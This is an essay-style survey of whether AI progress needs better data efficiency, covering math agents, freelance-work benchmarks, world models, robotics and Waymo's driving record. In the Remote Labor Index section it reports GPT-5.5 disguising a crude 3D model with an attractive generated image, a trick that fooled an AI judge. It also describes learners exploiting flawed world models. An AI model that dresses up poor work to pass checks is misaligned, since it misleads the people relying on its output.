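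OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The company then moved agents from other problems, showed them that solution, and used its coding tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. That is about 500 times as many words as Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

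Credit for the proof is in dispute. According to Scientific American, OpenAI used a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been pursuing, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted it after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies having seen their work. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely.

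The proof is strong evidence that poor data efficiency does not limit how good a system can get at mathematics, but it is almost no evidence about whether data efficiency has improved. OpenAI used a new model that it was still training, and did not say how much practice the model had had. The agents also used their 130 billion tokens to work on one problem, and a system can reason at such length whether it learned mathematics from few examples or many.

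### Paid work on a computer

Most paid work has no automatic checker like Lean. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 projects from professionals, mostly freelancers, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The projects took the professionals 29 hours on average, and half cost $200 or less. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

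In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8% by the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This rise isn't a clean measure of data efficiency either. Models can do better because they learn more from each example, because developers trained them on more examples, or because the test setup helps them more. The setup certainly changed. For its summer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out.

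Running the models was also expensive. Fable 5, which scored 15.8%, could spend up to $150 per project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the projects' average price of $633. At the same budget, a success rate of 41.3% would lower this to about $360, though someone would still have to sort the good results from the bad. Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, so this obstacle may not last.

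The center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge, and the results show how hard it would be to automate practice at this kind of work. The AI judge agreed well with people on the older models used to calibrate it. But it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture to go with it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. A developer who used such a judge to check work in training would reward tricks like this.

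Scores rose steeply anyway. Developers may have found better ways to check answers, paid for more human feedback, or benefited from skills that carried over from easily checked work such as programming. Any of these would support the view that present methods can still produce much more progress.

The index leaves out much of the work that would be hardest to practise automatically. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical jobs, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A high score on self-contained projects also may not carry over to ordinary employment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

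### One skill at a time

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, describes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* how laborious it can be to add a skill to a model. Researchers teach a model about a niche in healthcare or finance by finding or generating a large amount of text on it, then cleaning, deduplicating and paraphrasing that text. They may build many simulated environments, each for a narrow set of tasks, to teach a model to use a web browser. Ng thinks people generalise far more widely than models do, and from far less practice, but he still expects piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress.

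The environments are often copies of real software. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee told them that a good imitation of a complicated product, such as the office messaging program Slack, costs around $300,000. They also cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on computing power.

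So far money has been less of a constraint than people. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. In some fields, though, experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that training models to resist hidden malicious instructions requires specialists in such attacks, and that the number available to hire is limited. He warned that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

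### Easy questions

A model that learned its skills piecemeal might have gaps where nobody thought to train it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a group of four question variants only if a model answered each variant correctly four times, the five averaged 86%. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each of those 16 answers would pass only 61% of the groups. The actual score is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got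 wrong every time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In most of these, models misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

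These results do not mean that people are more reliable overall. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed. On a single attempt, people correctly answered 91% of the questions they tried, which is worse than the best models, even though the researchers had thrown out the questions people found hardest. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

The visual weakness is also shrinking fast. GPT-6 Astra was consistently right on 74% of the groups of visual questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 90%. Anthropic's Fable went from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Ordinary development therefore seems able to close this kind of gap once developers know about it, whether by adding visual data or by getting models to learn more from the data they have. The remaining errors matter most where nothing checks for them, because a misread figure in a firm's accounts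 may go unnoticed for months, while Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step.

### How much work is common enough?

In the accounting example, suppose customers pay $20 for each set of accounts and running the model costs $5 per set. The developer then needs about 2.3 million sales to recover the $34 million. For a task that the whole world needs only 10,000 times a year, recovering that sum would take more than two centuries, even if the developer won every customer.

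The total cost depends on how much skills carry over from one task to another. Training one skill of this size for each of two thousand jobs would cost $68 billion, which the largest AI companies could raise. If each job needed twenty such skills and nothing carried over between them, the cost would be about $1.4 trillion. There is little evidence on how much skills carry over. One founder told Barber and Denain that practice at mathematics carries over to other abilities less well than other kinds of practice. If Amodei is right that practice on a wide enough range of tasks produces general skill, developers won't have to pay to train most of the twenty skills separately.

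Patel counts software engineering among the jobs whose daily problems are too unfamiliar for AI developers to train models on in advance, although many people expect AI to take over programming first. He would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, when he wrote the essay.

However, the bet is a poor test of his argument about learning. Patel expects demand for engineers to rise largely because AI makes them more productive. Cheaper software could lead companies to order so much more of it that they hire more engineers, even if AI does most of the programming. Demand could also fall in a recession while models were still failing at unfamiliar problems. A more informative test would put a trained model and a new employee in a firm whose software and procedures have never appeared in any training data, and count how many corrections each needs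 before it can work alone.

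## Can practice inside a learned world model replace real experience?

Programs that practise inside a learned world model have beaten people at some video games after about two hours of real play. One learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of other players, without playing the game. Robots have gained less so far. Their developers use imagined practice to supplement real practice rather than replace it, because a learned world model makes more mistakes when a robot does something new.

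### How imagined practice works

For a robot that is learning to unscrew bottle lids, training with a world model runs in a loop:

1. The robot makes some real attempts and records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed.
2. A network learns from these recordings to predict the next state and reward.
3. Starting from a recorded state, the policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) picks an action and the predictor supplies the result. After several such steps, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy as if the attempt had been real.
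4. The robot tries the new policy on real bottles.
5. The predictor trains on the new recordings, and the loop starts again.

Rich Sutton published this loop in 1991 under the name Dyna. The robot spends real time only on steps 1 and 4, while step 3 can run on as many chips as the developer can afford. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes the ideal, in which real interaction is used only to build the model and all the trial and error happens inside it.

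An imagined attempt rarely runs to the end of the task. The four agents compared in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) all imagine only 15 or 16 steps at a time. To take later rewards into account, such agents have another network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. An imagined run of H steps is then worth roughly

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H V(ŝ_H)

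Here r̂₁ to r̂_H are the predicted rewards, and V(ŝ_H) is the critic's estimate for the last imagined state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A program can also use its predictor to plan, by predicting the results of several possible actions just before it acts and choosing the best. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a wrong prediction during planning affects the next action, whereas a wrong prediction during practice changes the policy, which may then repeat the mistake.

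### Two hours of Atari

A standard test of data efficiency gives a program 100,000 decisions, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a program that uses its world model in two ways. Before each move, it searches through imagined sequences of actions, then trains its policy to pick the best move it found straight away next time. It also re-evaluates old recordings with its newest model, so it learns from the same real game more than once.

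The test scales scores so that random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29, and beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. But Breakout and Demon Attack alone supply about 40% of the total behind that average, and on some games the program learned almost nothing:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
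| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

In Freeway, the player scores only by crossing a busy road. If the program never gets across in its real play, the predictor has no example of a reward to learn from, and more imagined games cannot supply one.

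A program can also learn a lot from two hours of play without practising in imagination. BBF, which trains a larger network repeatedly on the same stored play, averaged 2.25 in the same comparison and scored 25.5 on Freeway. DreamerV3, which does practise in imagination, averaged 1.12. World models are therefore one of several ways to learn more from limited experience, at least in games this simple.

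### Diamonds without playing

Minecraft is a harder test. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to make wooden, stone and iron tools before mining a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Every copy succeeded within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play. Several strong rival methods got as far as making an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

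In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their next version, Dreamer 4, without live play. They gave it 2,541 hours of video of paid players, recorded with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The program first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised in imagined play. In tests on 1,000 real games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7% (seven games). An imitation learner built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

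Dreamer 4 got seven diamonds in a thousand games, which shows that the method can work, but any experienced player does far better. It also used more hours of play than DreamerV3, though it had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard, while DreamerV3 had simplified crafting commands. The main advance was that Dreamer 4 could learn from somebody else's play. That matters for robots, because a half-trained robot can break things while it practises.

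The researchers also divided the problem into 20 tasks, with rewards based on events marked in the recordings, such as making a tool. During the test, a fixed list of prompts led the program from one task to the next. The discount factor, which shrinks the value of later rewards, helps explain why the program needed these intermediate tasks. At Dreamer 4's value of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of its full value, and a diamond 24,000 steps away counts for practically nothing.

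Another of the paper's experiments may matter more for robotics, because videos on the web show what people do but not which muscles they moved or which keys they pressed. Hafner and colleagues tested how many action labels a world model needs by training it on all the video but giving it the players' actions for only part of it. They measured how well it predicted the effects of actions, on a scale from 0% for a model trained without any actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, it reached 85% on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%.

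The model could also apply what it had learned to new surroundings. When its training included action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it still reached 76% and 80% in two other regions of the game, full of lava and black towers, that appeared only in unlabelled video. A robot's world model might therefore learn most of its physics from ordinary film and need only a modest amount of robot data. But the players in the unlabelled videos used the same controls as those in the labelled ones, whereas a robot's claw moves differently from a human hand.

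*Embodied Graph* (2026) describes a successor that needs less live play. Its world model represents relations between things, and it was the only method in the paper's comparison to find diamonds within 5 million steps. DreamerV3, which had 100 million steps in its original experiment, was one of the methods that failed at that limit. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so this doesn't establish a twentyfold reduction in live play.

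### Predicting a summary of the scene

Dreamer 4 learns to represent a scene by reconstructing its pixels. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, thinks this is the wrong target. He points out that people who imagine a glass falling off a table don't work out where every splinter will land (reported in 蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). His alternative, called JEPA, predicts an abstract representation of the scene, a set of numbers that can leave out unpredictable detail. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, replies that his program also predicts in an abstract space, even though it learns from pixels, and he doubts that a model should discard so much detail.

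*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested the abstract approach on robot arms. Meta's researchers first trained a network to fill in hidden parts of internet videos, using 22 million clips and images. They then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how each arm movement would change the first network's representation. The robot video had no reward labels and included failed attempts.

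When the task is to pick up a cup, the robot gets a photograph of the goal. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and refines the most promising ones over ten rounds. It makes the movement whose predicted result is closest to the photograph, then looks again and plans the next one.

The arms were tested in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an imitation learner first trained on more than a million robot recordings, succeeded in 15% of the cup trials and 10% of the box trials. That is a large difference for so little robot data, though V-JEPA 2 had already learned a great deal from internet videos about how things move.

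The tasks were also easier than the percentages suggest. For each one, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, such as the claw holding the cup, and the program switched between them after a fixed number of moves. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. Planning each movement took 16 seconds, far longer than the movement itself. A comparison system built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per movement, so placing one cup with it would have taken over an hour.

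### Why small errors ruin long predictions

A world model that predicts far ahead uses its own predictions as input. Suppose each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. The chance that the model is right throughout n steps is then pⁿ:

| Right per step | 15 steps | 100 steps | 1,400 steps | 24,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 86% | 37% | Under 1 in a million | Practically 0 |
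| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 25% | Practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 87% | 9% |

The last column corresponds to a 20-minute search for a diamond. A model would need to be right 99.997% of the time to have an even chance of predicting the whole search correctly.

Real errors are rarely independent, and their effects vary. A misplaced cloud doesn't matter when the task is to mine a diamond, but a missing pickaxe spoils everything that follows. It may also put the model in a situation unlike anything in its training data, where further errors are more likely. Limited memory causes errors too. Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, so if a player looks away from something for longer than that, the model may render it wrongly when the player turns back.

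The usual remedy is to keep imagined runs short. *DexWAC* (2026), a system for robot hands, starts each run from a real observation and stops it before errors build up. The critic then has to estimate the rewards that would come after the run ends, so short runs work best when real attempts have already shown where the rewards are.

Predicting over longer units of time reduces the number of steps. If a model can jump ten steps at once and each jump is right 95% of the time, it predicts 100 steps correctly 60% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that takes single steps at 99%. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several predictors. The higher ones predict further ahead and leave out details that change too quickly to predict, while the lower ones plan how to reach each intermediate goal. The system produced better plans than a single-level model and used less computation, but the researchers have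 not yet tested it controlling a physical robot.

A related method, HWM, has been tested on a real robot arm. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports that HWM raised the arm's success at picking up and placing objects from 0% to 70% by predicting at several time scales. The same paper cites studies in which planning over long periods failed even with a perfect world model. One reason is that a program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible action sequences. With ten choices at every step, there are a quadrillion sequences of 15 actions.

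### How a learner exploits a flawed model

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever actions score well, including those that score well only because the world model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that lids come off when a robot's claw taps them, the policy will learn to tap. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in 2018, when a program they had trained entirely inside a learned model of a game found ways to win that did not work in the real game. They made the model's predictions more random so that its errors were harder to exploit.

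The most detailed recent study is *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026). It uses a game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. The policy practised only in imagined games of 1,400 steps, nearly a hundred times the usual length, and then played real games against the program supplied with the software.

A policy trained only in imagined games won no real games. Longer imagined games and different rewards raised the win rate to 34%, but with further training the policy went from winning half of its real test games to winning almost none within about six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the imagined games indicated this drop. The policy had learned to avoid fights because the predictor over-rewarded heroes for safely collecting experience points and the scoring penalized them for dying.

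The world model predicted the right number of fallen towers in its original training games, but 79% too many in games played by the new policy, because that policy got into situations that the earlier players had not.

Two changes allowed training to continue. The world model kept learning from the policy's latest real games, and a penalty kept the policy close to whichever version had done best in real games so far. The final policy won 421 of 600 real games, or 70%. With the policy's own training unchanged, correcting the world model raised the win rate by about 9 percentage points, so a good deal of the improvement came from elsewhere, including the use of real results as a check. All the wins came from one side of the map, and even the supplied program never won from the other side.

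The whole process took about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy, and Kieto does not claim to be data-efficient. Real games are easy to run on a computer, but a robot that needed 46,000 real trials to check its imagined practice would save little real-world experience.

An agent can also learn a good policy even with a bad world model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five well-known agents on Pong, a table-tennis game won by the first player to reach 21 points. Four beat the built-in opponent by about 18 to 21 points, and the fifth, DreamerV3, lost by 5.5. The researchers then froze each agent's finished world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. In the real game, the new policies for the first four lost by about 10 to 21 points, and DreamerV3's lost by 20.9. Videos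 of the imagined games showed balls that vanished or turned round in mid-air.

The pattern was similar when the team tested four agents on all 26 Atari games. The new policy did worse on 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the agent. The team trained each agent only once, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model in such a loop needs to be accurate only about situations close to the agent's current play, because new real data keep correcting it. When they tested this by freezing the world models partway through training, two agents got worse, one was slightly affected, one did no worse and one showed no clear pattern, so the explanation is at best partial. An extra penalty for mispredicting the ball improved four of the five world models, though no policy trained inside them won on average. The ball takes up very few pixels,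 so getting it wrong adds little to the error of a model trained to reproduce the whole picture. That supports LeCun's criticism of pixel prediction, but the improvement here depended on the researchers specifying that the ball mattered.

A program could also learn when its predictions are unreliable. In an experiment in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, a version of DreamerV3 that accounted for uncertainty in its predictions reached the goal of a maze at step 190, while the ordinary version reached it at step 362.

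### What real robots gain

Robot recordings mostly show people succeeding, so a world model trained on them predicts success too often. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six models on 1,750 sequences of actions, comparing the predicted videos with what the same actions did in a physics simulator. All six did worse on actions that differed from the expert demonstrations. The error in the predicted path of the robot's grippers rose by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 centimetres, which is enough to miss the rim of a cup. Some of the wrong videos looked convincing. Training on slips, random movements and failed attempts helped, nearly halving the overall error of one model.

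Even Dreamer 4 needed such a precaution. Half the data for its later training showed players completing a task, and the researchers didn't train the predictor on that half, so that it wouldn't predict success for every attempt.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much imagined practice improves a real robot's performance. The robot attempted several tasks, and the researchers used the recordings to correct a video world model, which then generated imagined attempts for the robot to learn from. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. Training on the imagined attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points, so most of the improvement did not depend on them.

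Other developers describe the same split between real and imagined practice. *WorldSample* (2026) turns each real attempt at a precise assembly task into several imagined variations, and presents this as a way to extend physical practice without replacing it. *World Model for Robot Learning* describes newer methods in which the policy's real attempts improve the world model, which then improves the policy. These systems need fewer real trials, but they still need several rounds of them, and a robot has to wait for the results of each round. Developers of self-driving cars use learned simulators in a similar way.

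### Does imagined practice count as data efficiency?

Byrnes argued from the example of AlphaZero that any comparison with people should count imagined practice as well as real experience. Counting it makes a large difference in the robot-control tests in *EfficientZero V2*. The paper's program looks at 32 imagined states before each action, while TD-MPC2, a competing program, looks at 9,216. Over 100,000 real steps, that comes to 3.2 million imagined states for the first and about 920 million for the second. On tasks where both get direct readings of the robot's position, they score about the same after the same amount of real experience (723 and 741 on average), but TD-MPC2 needs nearly 300 times as much experience if imagined states are counted.

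Whether to count imagined practice as data depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the brain uses a better learning method should count both real and imagined practice. A company that has to film apron packers should count only real events, because it can't speed those up. The argument that AI needs a breakthrough to get past slow real-world data also concerns only real events, so for that argument imagined practice does count as a gain in data efficiency.

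Imagined practice must also take little enough time and computing power to be worthwhile. Dreamer 4's world model produces about 21 frames a second on one chip, roughly the speed of Minecraft itself, so it saves time only if many copies run at once, and running many copies of the game would be just as easy. In mathematics and programming, where a fast program can already check the work, a learned imitation of that program would usually be slower and less accurate. Imagined practice would help most where real attempts are slow, dangerous or expensive, but the data needed to train an accurate world model are also hardest to get in those areas.

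### Do language models already contain world models?

If a language model already knew how actions change the world, developers might not need to train a separate predictor. In a talk printed in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, Pascale Fung argues that language models learn about the world from descriptions and so can't predict real forces. Fung co-founded LeCun's company and has a stake in the answer. Fung cites a test of physical understanding on which people score 95.9% and models that handle text and images score about 50%, but several of the models in the talk's comparisons, such as GPT-4o, are old.

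Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested the question more directly in 2024. They trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, and its directions implied a map with streets that do not exist. In 2025, Vafa's group trained another model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces between them, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Both models had learned patterns that were good enough for their original task, but not the street map or the law of gravity behind those patterns.

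Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem in 2025 that seems to point the other way. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out an approximate model of the agent's surroundings from which goals it chooses to pursue. For example, suppose a button sometimes turns on a light. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals for its next hundred presses, having the light come on at most k times or more than k times, and repeats the offer with different values of k. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows how often it expects the light to come on. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent is more reliable and the goals take more steps.

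The theorem doesn't contradict the taxi result. An agent that could reach any address despite closed streets would need an accurate map, but the taxi model couldn't reliably get around closures. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its surroundings and has goals that extend beyond the next step. The theorem can't establish that a particular language model contains a world model until someone shows that the model reliably achieves a wide range of goals. Results from small models trained on one kind of data also reveal little about a system like GPT-6 Astra, which needed fewer moves than the median person on most levels of unfamiliar games. By the theorem's logic, that performance is some evidence that Astra forms a usable model of each game while it plays.

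A language model may already use knowledge of this kind when it chooses actions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found that agents operating a computer with a tutorial to follow gained little from a separate step of predicting the results of their actions. In one of the methods it tested, the same language model proposed three actions, predicted the results of each and scored them. The predictions may add little if the model already used the same knowledge to propose the actions.

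Language models can also write a world model as a program, as they did for the ARC-AGI-3 games with Zeng and colleagues' software. *Tycho* (2026) tests the same approach. One version completed levels with 57% as many actions as the human baseline, though it completed fewer levels than another version. The player can check such a program against every move so far, and if its rules are correct, it stays accurate however many steps ahead the player plans. This works for games whose rules fit into a short program. Nobody has such a program for an apron sliding into plastic wrapping, so a robot packer still has to learn from video and from its own attempts.

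## What do driving and robotics show?

Waymo's self-driving cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but they took many years to develop and needed far more practice than a person does. Some robots can now copy a short task after one demonstration, though they fail about 40% of the time and first had to train on a huge collection of recordings. Cars and robots can't practise on real objects faster than real time, so the argument for a breakthrough should be strongest in these fields.

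### Twenty hours against millions of miles

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 500 miles at 25 miles an hour. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about 540,000 times as far. Knoche adds that Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using the company's driving software, which a person has to supervise.

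Patel also counts everything a 16-year-old has learned about the physical world, and still puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's driverless miles took about 14 million hours, only 150 times as long. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's miles took about 3,700 times as long. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla's road mileage, but it fits Waymo's only if simulated miles are included.

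Even these ratios don't measure how much practice the cars needed. Waymo's cars could already drive alone when they covered those 271.3 million miles, so most of that distance is like the miles a taxi driver covers after passing the driving test. Waymo also learns from those miles, but no published figure separates practice from ordinary service.

In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024. Waymo collected road data and also had its software drive billions of miles in simulation.

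In February 2026, Waymo introduced a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained the model further to produce matching camera and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser light). Engineers can ask the simulator for scenes with a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way. They can also replay a real drive with one decision changed, for example to see whether the car could have safely gone ahead instead of giving way.

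Most companies train their simulators only on their own road data, which leaves out events their cars have never encountered. Training on general video helps fill that gap. But Waymo's announcement shows what the simulations look like but doesn't measure how much they improve the driving. Waymo's cars had already driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by then, so this simulator can't explain most of the earlier progress.

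### The record on city streets

By November 2026 the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. Through June, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for comparable human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

Waymo calculates these figures itself, and it raises the human crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. Results varied by city. The rate of reportable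 crashes was 35% lower than for human drivers in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) quotes two cautions from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. The software keeps changing, so data from older miles may not reflect how the cars drive today. Remote staff also step in when a car has trouble, so the safety record reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff.

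The record is weaker on freeways, which the human benchmark excludes. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

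Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents would not appear in its crash statistics. People sometimes drive into closures too, and a handful of cases is too few to show that Waymo's cars do it more often. The repetition is more worrying, because the company had paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, changed its system and begun to restore the service in late July. A new driver who has never encountered a closed freeway usually knows what cones and police cars mean from years as a passenger, whereas Waymo's cars still failed to apply what they had learned over hundreds of lifetimes' worth of miles.

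### Did incremental work succeed?

Incremental improvement was largely enough for city driving. Waymo surpassed the human standard with a system far less data-efficient than a teenager. But the methods of 2009 would hardly have been enough. AlexNet came three years later and the transformer eight, and Freethink lists both as past breakthroughs. The record is therefore better evidence that incremental work can finish a job once the main methods exist than that it can do the whole job.

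Narayanan and Kapoor draw a less hopeful lesson from the same history. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, and the better data they collected there improved the cars further. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to the need to prove each fleet safe before expanding it.

Such proof takes longer with a smaller fleet. By Waymo's figures, comparable human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so it covers 4.8 million miles in little more than a week. A fleet one hundredth the size would take over two years to drive that far.

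Better data efficiency would not remove this wait. A car that learned to drive in 20 hours would still need millions of miles to show that it rarely injures anyone, unless regulators accepted a short driving test, as they do for teenagers. Reimer thinks that as automated cars spread, the public will want them to be far safer than human drivers. Developers therefore spent some of the two decades meeting a standard that no human learner faces, and a breakthrough in learning would have saved only the rest of that time.

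The two decades are also a poor guide to how long the next physical skill will take, because developers can now start with methods that did not exist in 2009. Waymo opened in four cities between 2020 and 2024 and was operating in 13 areas by November 2026, which suggests that each new city takes less work. But it still has trouble on freeways a year after passengers in California could first ride on them. Driving skill seems to transfer more easily to new cities than to new kinds of road.

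Transformer reports that both camps cite driving. Their conclusions could both be right. Davidson's side points to teenagers learning to drive as proof that a much better way of learning exists, and sceptics expect other real-world skills to take AI as long as driving did.

### Is the car's computer too small?

Knoche suggests that much of the cars' need for data comes from the small size of their networks. The network that steers a car has to fit in the memory of the car's computer, and Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes. At four bits per parameter, that holds at most 32 billion parameters. The human brain has about 150 trillion connections, so if one connection is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 4,700 times larger than the largest network that would fit.

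Knoche doesn't calculate how much data the extra size would save, but the Chinchilla law allows a rough estimate. Making a compute-optimal model 4,700 times larger would cut the data it needs by a factor of six to eight. But a car's driving model has probably trained on far more data than the optimal amount for its size. If it trained on a hundred times that amount, the same increase in size would cut the data it needs by a factor of 100 to 200.

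That is about as large as the 150-fold gap between Waymo's driverless hours and a teenager's lifetime waking hours. The match may be a coincidence, since the law describes text, the memory figure is Tesla's, and not all of the 14 million hours were used for training. Still, the numbers alone don't rule out the explanation.

A stronger objection is that the model that learns from real driving doesn't have to be the one that runs in the car. A company could train a huge model in a data centre on a modest amount of real driving, then have it drive in simulation to produce examples for the small model in the car. Kim and colleagues used this kind of distillation on language models and kept most of the larger system's advantage. The small model might still need many examples, but cars wouldn't have to collect them on the road. If the small size of in-car models were the main obstacle, this approach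 ought to make a very data-efficient driver possible now. Knoche himself thinks a few ideas are missing too.

The memory limit matters more for how well the finished car can drive. Knoche argues that each onboard computer sets a ceiling on reliability, and that more miles and better simulators can bring a car closer to that ceiling but can't raise it. A company could test this by training a larger network on the same data and putting it in a car with a bigger computer.

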